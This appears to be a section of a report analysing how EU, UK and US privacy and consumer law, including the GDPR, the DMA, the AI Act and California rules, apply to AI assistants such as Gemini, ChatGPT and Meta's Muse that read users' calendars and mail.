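The company that runs an AI assistant has to follow the law on personal information, even if its users disagree about how the assistant should use it. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so users there depend on state laws and a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

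Statutes and final court rulings bind companies. Regulators publish guidance on how they expect to apply the law, but a court may disagree. Many legal arguments about assistants that read a user's mail have even less authority, because they extend rulings about social networks and pharmacies to products that judges have hardly considered.

### Whether a calendar may feed an assistant

Under the GDPR, processing personal data includes retrieving, consulting, using or disclosing it. The law therefore applies as soon as Gemini opens the clinic appointment, even if the answer never mentions it. The company needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent, a contract that makes the processing necessary, or a legitimate interest that the user's interests don't outweigh.

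The company must also respect purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), it may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with them. The company can ask for consent to a new use. If it doesn't, and no statute authorizes that use, Article 6(4) requires it to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The table applies the five factors the article lists to two uses of the appointment.

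| Factor | Keeping the appointment's hour free | Suggesting prenatal yoga |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since people keep calendars to avoid clashes | Weak |
| Setting and relationship | The user expects the calendar company to know when they are busy | The user never asked the calendar company about their health |
| Nature of the data | A time | Probable health data |
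| Possible consequences | A more convenient plan | Distress, or disclosure to someone who sees the screen |
| Safeguards | The assistant can receive the hour without the title | Google's guardrail, if it acts early enough |

Only the first use looks compatible. Google could argue that a calendar is for planning someone's week, but that supports only the first use, because the yoga class depends on the reason for the visit. Hogan Lovells' *Compatibility test* reports that EU regulators think the rule should prevent uses people might find "unexpected, inappropriate or otherwise objectionable", so surprise has some legal weight.

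The test constrains Google more than OpenAI. Google collects the appointment through its calendar service and then gives it to an assistant, so the purpose has arguably changed. OpenAI first receives the appointment when the user connects an outside calendar to ChatGPT, and can say that its purpose from the start was to help the user. It would then have to show that "helping the user" is specific enough to be a specified purpose. If it is, purpose limitation restricts very little, since almost any suggestion could count as help.

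KC and colleagues point out that a legal purpose doesn't correspond exactly to contextual integrity, which also depends on who receives information and on what conditions. The five factors narrow the difference because they include the setting in which the company collected the data and the company's relationship with the person. But a company considers these factors only once it accepts that its purpose has changed.

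The UK's test for using personal data for a new purpose is in Article 8A, a new article in its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A British company that originally relied on consent will usually need fresh consent to use the data for a new purpose.

### Meta's loss in the EU Court of Justice

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' Facebook data with data from the company's other services and from outside websites without the users' consent. The company appealed, and a German court asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret the GDPR. The Court's July 2023 ruling in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* is the closest thing to a precedent for assistants that draw on several services.

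The Court held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR while investigating a dominant company, as long as it cooperates with the data protection authorities. It also held that a company can use a contract as its legal basis for processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to what the contract promises. Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* explains that personalized content may be useful to a social network's users, but that in the Court's view it "does not appear" necessary to provide the network. The Court left the final decision on this to the German judges.

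The Court also rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's personalized advertising. According to William Fry's *AdTech update CJEU landmark data protection ruling for online and behavioural advertising*, it reasoned that users wouldn't reasonably expect such extensive processing without their consent, even on a free service. Consent to a dominant company can still be valid, but users must be able to refuse processing that the service doesn't need without giving up the service.

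This matters for Gemini because Google relies on its contract with European users when it handles data from connected services. An assistant has a better case than a social network. If a user asks when their flight leaves, Gemini can't answer without the airline's email. The case is weaker for suggesting Saturday plans, since Gemini could suggest a market using only the free hours in the calendar. Google might answer that users signed up for personal rather than generic suggestions. A court would then have to decide how far a company can make data necessary by the way it defines its service.

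### Combining services under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act has a stricter rule for the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or use that data in a service it provides separately, unless the user is given a specific choice and consents. The gatekeeper can't rely on a contract or legitimate interest instead. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year, which would restrict pop-ups like the ones Google has used to promote Personal Intelligence.

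In September 2023, the European Commission designated Search, YouTube, Maps and several other Google services. It decided not to designate Gmail, and Google Calendar wasn't on the list either. Article 5(2) therefore probably doesn't apply when Gemini reads only the clinic appointment. It seems to apply when Gemini uses the searches, and when it combines them with the appointment, which makes a pregnancy look likely. It should also apply when a user connects Gmail to AI Mode, because AI Mode is part of Search.

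German users have some further protection. In October 2023 Google gave the Bundeskartellamt binding commitments to offer a similar choice for more than 25 other services, including Gmail and Google Assistant.

The Commission fined Meta €200 million under Article 5(2) in April 2025 because people on Facebook and Instagram had to either pay or let Meta combine their data for advertising. A month later, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne interpreted "combining" narrowly. It refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on public posts, partly because putting posts from two services into one training set doesn't connect any particular person's data. Google couldn't easily use this reasoning to defend Gemini, which looks up one person's searches and calendar to connect them.

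### Sensitive facts that no record states

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, among other subjects, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The Saturday user's records don't mention a pregnancy, so the protection depends on whether Article 9 covers inferences.

The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers sensitive information that can be inferred from other data. In 2022 it decided that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner could reveal their sexual orientation. In October 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. In the Meta case it held that Article 9 applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct, whether the company was looking for it, or whether it concerns the user or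 someone else. So a guess that a user is pregnant would probably fall under Article 9 even if she had been searching on her sister's behalf.

Google can rely on its contract with the user alone for the restaurant booking. An ordinary contract isn't among the ten exceptions, though, so for the appointment Google also needs one of those, most plausibly the user's "explicit consent" for a specified purpose. Google's warning that connected data may concern health helps it argue that it has this consent. But the general consent a user gives by tapping to connect a calendar may not be explicit enough to cover health data, and that argument is untested.

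Taken literally, these rulings are too broad. Nearly every mailbox contains health information, so an email provider might need explicit consent just to run a spam filter. A court could sensibly distinguish software that handles messages regardless of their subject from software that extracts a medical fact from one. The Meta ruling makes that harder, because it applies the prohibition regardless of the company's purpose.

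In another case, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems received advertisements related to his sexual orientation, although he had never put it on his Facebook profile. IRIS Merlin's *EUCJ judgement* explains that Facebook had gathered data about his activities on other websites. Schrems had mentioned his orientation at a public panel, but the EU Court of Justice held in October 2024 that this didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising.

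The Court also held that a social network must limit the age and type of the personal data it uses to target advertisements, according to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*. This part of the ruling applies the GDPR's data minimization principle, which also covers assistants. A company whose assistant searches ten years of mail to plan one weekend would have to explain why it needs that much data.

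### What the company owes the friend

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". The European Commission's *What does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) govern?* gives the example of someone who uses a private address book to invite friends to a party. A user who asks Muse to send dinner invitations that take account of friends' allergies is doing much the same thing, so the user owes those friends no privacy notice. But the Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly, and in 2014 it refused to exempt a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street.

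The exemption doesn't extend to the company. According to Recital 18, one of the explanatory passages before the GDPR's articles, the law still applies to those who provide the means of processing personal data for household activities. Under Article 14, a company that obtains personal data from someone other than the person concerned must tell that person who it is, why it is using the data, what kinds of data it has and where they came from. It must do this within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or discloses the data to someone else. If this applies to the files that Muse keeps on users' contacts, Meta has to tell the friend about the file on them.

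One of Meta's two possible defenses is that it is a processor acting for the user. Article 14 binds only controllers, which decide why and how to process data. This defense would suit a service that just stores an address book. It suits Muse less well, because Meta instructed Muse to update the files every hour and specified what to put in them.

The other defense is that informing everyone who appears in a mailbox would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. That is plausible for people who appear only as an email address, and a notice would reveal to each of them that the user has Muse. A company that relies on this exception must still protect these people's rights, for instance by publishing the information a notice would have contained.

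A message that mentions the friend's depression raises a harder problem under Article 9, since the user can't give explicit consent for the friend. The friend can ask Meta for a copy of their data, and can object to the processing if Meta relies on legitimate interest. Neither right helps much if the friend doesn't know the file exists. Because Muse opened to users in the EU only in December 2026, these arguments still rest only on the text of the GDPR.

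### Which manipulation the AI Act bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

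The late-night headphones example would probably fall outside both bans. Choosing the moment when a user feels lonely might count as a manipulative technique, but one overpriced purchase is hardly significant harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission excludes loneliness from the protected social situations because anyone can experience it. It says exploiting loneliness may still fall under the first ban, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. The case would be stronger if the assistant sold the user something every Sunday for a year, because the act's recitals cover harm that accumulates over time.

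A distorting effect is enough, even if the company didn't intend it. But the word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers techniques that software has learned from sales records without anyone choosing them.

Older consumer law may reach more of these cases because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits aggressive selling that is likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't. Courts consider, among other factors, whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the buyer's judgment. A recent separation is more likely to qualify than an ordinary lonely evening. It could therefore be unlawful for an assistant to promote a spa day to someone because it has read about their breakup, even if the spa day costs little. But the company might argue that it didn't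 know about the breakup because only its software had read about it.

### Reasonable expectations in California

California's privacy law requires a business to limit its use of personal information to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. The state's regulations connect this to what consumers reasonably expect, which depends on five things:

- the relationship between the consumer and the business
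- the type, nature and amount of information
- the source of the information and how the business collected it
- how clear and prominent the business's explanations were
- how obvious it was to the consumer that other companies would be involved

A business can also use information for another disclosed purpose if that purpose is compatible with the setting in which it collected the information. For anything else, it needs consent. The regulations give the example of a cloud storage company that uses customers' information to develop an unrelated facial recognition service, which is only weakly related to what those customers expected.

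For the clinic appointment, Californian law leads to a similar result to European law, but clear explanations to users matter more in California. If Google prominently tells users that Gemini will infer health needs from their calendars, it can change what they reasonably expect. Any test based on expectations has this weakness, although the other four factors in Californian law limit how much a notice can achieve.

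California law counts inferences that a business uses to build a profile as personal information. It also treats the contents of mail, email and text messages as sensitive unless the business is their intended recipient. People can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information to what an average consumer would expect from the service they requested. A business is exempt from this limit if it doesn't use the information to infer anything about the person, but an assistant that works out a user's tastes from their email would be unlikely to qualify.

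California has begun to enforce the rule on purposes. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that it broke the rule by sending advertisers the titles of articles people had read, including titles that suggested a diagnosis. The settlement doesn't show what a court would have decided, but a list of article titles is similar to the Saturday user's searches.

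Washington State's My Health My Data Act is more explicit about inference. It protects health information that a company infers from other kinds of data, including by machine learning. Companies generally need consent to collect more of this information than a requested service needs. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigns shoppers a pregnancy score based on their purchases. The federal health privacy rule, by contrast, applies to a clinic but generally not to the company whose calendar stores a patient's appointment there.

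### Quiet changes to privacy terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may break the law if it adopts looser data practices, such as using existing data to train AI, and tells people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

The warning isn't binding, but it draws on earlier cases. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program, of changing its privacy policy so that it could rent out information it had collected under the old one. The settlement required Gateway to get people's consent before sharing the older information. In 2023 the FTC settled with the genetic testing company 1Health over similar changes.

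These cases are relevant to people who connected Gmail to Search before Google's October 2026 exception for advertising. Google could argue that its change wasn't surreptitious because it was published, but Gateway had also posted its new policy online, and the FTC still considered it unfair to apply that policy to old data. Google's best argument may be that the exception refers only to people who choose to make their data available, although that again raises the question of what they thought they were choosing. Both FTC cases settled, so no judge ruled on the theory in either.

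US law doesn't generally require an AI assistant to be loyal to its user. A human agent who buys or sells on someone's behalf usually has a duty to work in that person's best interest. *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by the US privacy group EPIC, warns that calling Meta's Muse an "agent" may wrongly suggest that it has the same duty.

### What regulators advise about agents

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on AI agents that gave early views, not formal guidance. The office was concerned that companies may define purposes too broadly so that agents can take on open-ended tasks. "Helping the user" has this problem as a specified purpose. The office was also concerned that agents may process more information than a task needs and infer sensitive facts when nobody intended them to. It said that organizations remain responsible for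 the agents they develop or use, and that it can be hard to tell which company in a chain is the controller.

In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority advised people, mainly for security reasons, not to use OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on computers that hold sensitive data, such as financial records or identity documents. For an ordinary user, that advice is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a personal agent, which is useful largely because it reads such records.

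### What the digital omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its proposed changes to the GDPR haven't become law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on a position, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. In mid-November *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

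The member states rejected the Commission's most significant proposed change to the definition of personal data, under which data that could identify someone would not always have counted as personal. They also opposed a new article, 88c, on using legitimate interest as a basis for AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported their opposition in April. By June, Denmark was complaining in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that there was "not much simplification left".

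Two of the surviving proposals could affect assistants. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), one would simplify the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations. The other would allow companies to process some sensitive data when they develop and operate AI systems, with safeguards that the member states have added. In its draft, the Commission intended this for sensitive data that remains in a system despite efforts to keep it out. A company that couldn't remove such data without disproportionate effort would have had to stop the system from using it in answers, so even that draft wouldn't have permitted the yoga suggestion.

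The EU has already adopted a separate omnibus for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reported that the omnibus bans "nudifier" apps and keeps the law's main provisions. The Council gave the omnibus final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The same products in Europe and the United States

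Companies often release personal features in the United States first, and some of them have different defaults in Europe.

| Product or feature | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 in the EU |
| Gmail's smart features | On by default | Off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland |
| ChatGPT's wider recall of past chats, for free users | On from June 2025 for people who already had memory on | Off until the user opts in |
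| Advertising based on chats with Meta AI | From December 16, 2025 | Not in the EU or the UK at first |
| Muse | September 8, 2026 | December 2026 in the EU |
| Dots | September 29, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The defaults are better evidence of the law's influence than the launch dates. OpenAI asks only Europeans to opt in to the same memory feature, which would be hard to explain if the law made no difference. The delay in bringing Dots to Europe may have had more to do with capacity than with regulation, because OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan on the same day.

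Meta's advertising change reached further than the table shows. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, compared Instagram's old and new privacy policies and found that the new one also covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. Meta could therefore collect data about someone who had never used the chatbot when a friend mentioned them to it.

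The gap between American and European users is smaller for features that are off everywhere until the user turns them on, as Gemini's app connections were at launch. Americans and Europeans take much the same step when they connect Gmail. Europeans have stronger rights afterward, including a GDPR rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. But that rule applies only where a company relies on consent, and Google relies on its contract with the user for data from connected services.
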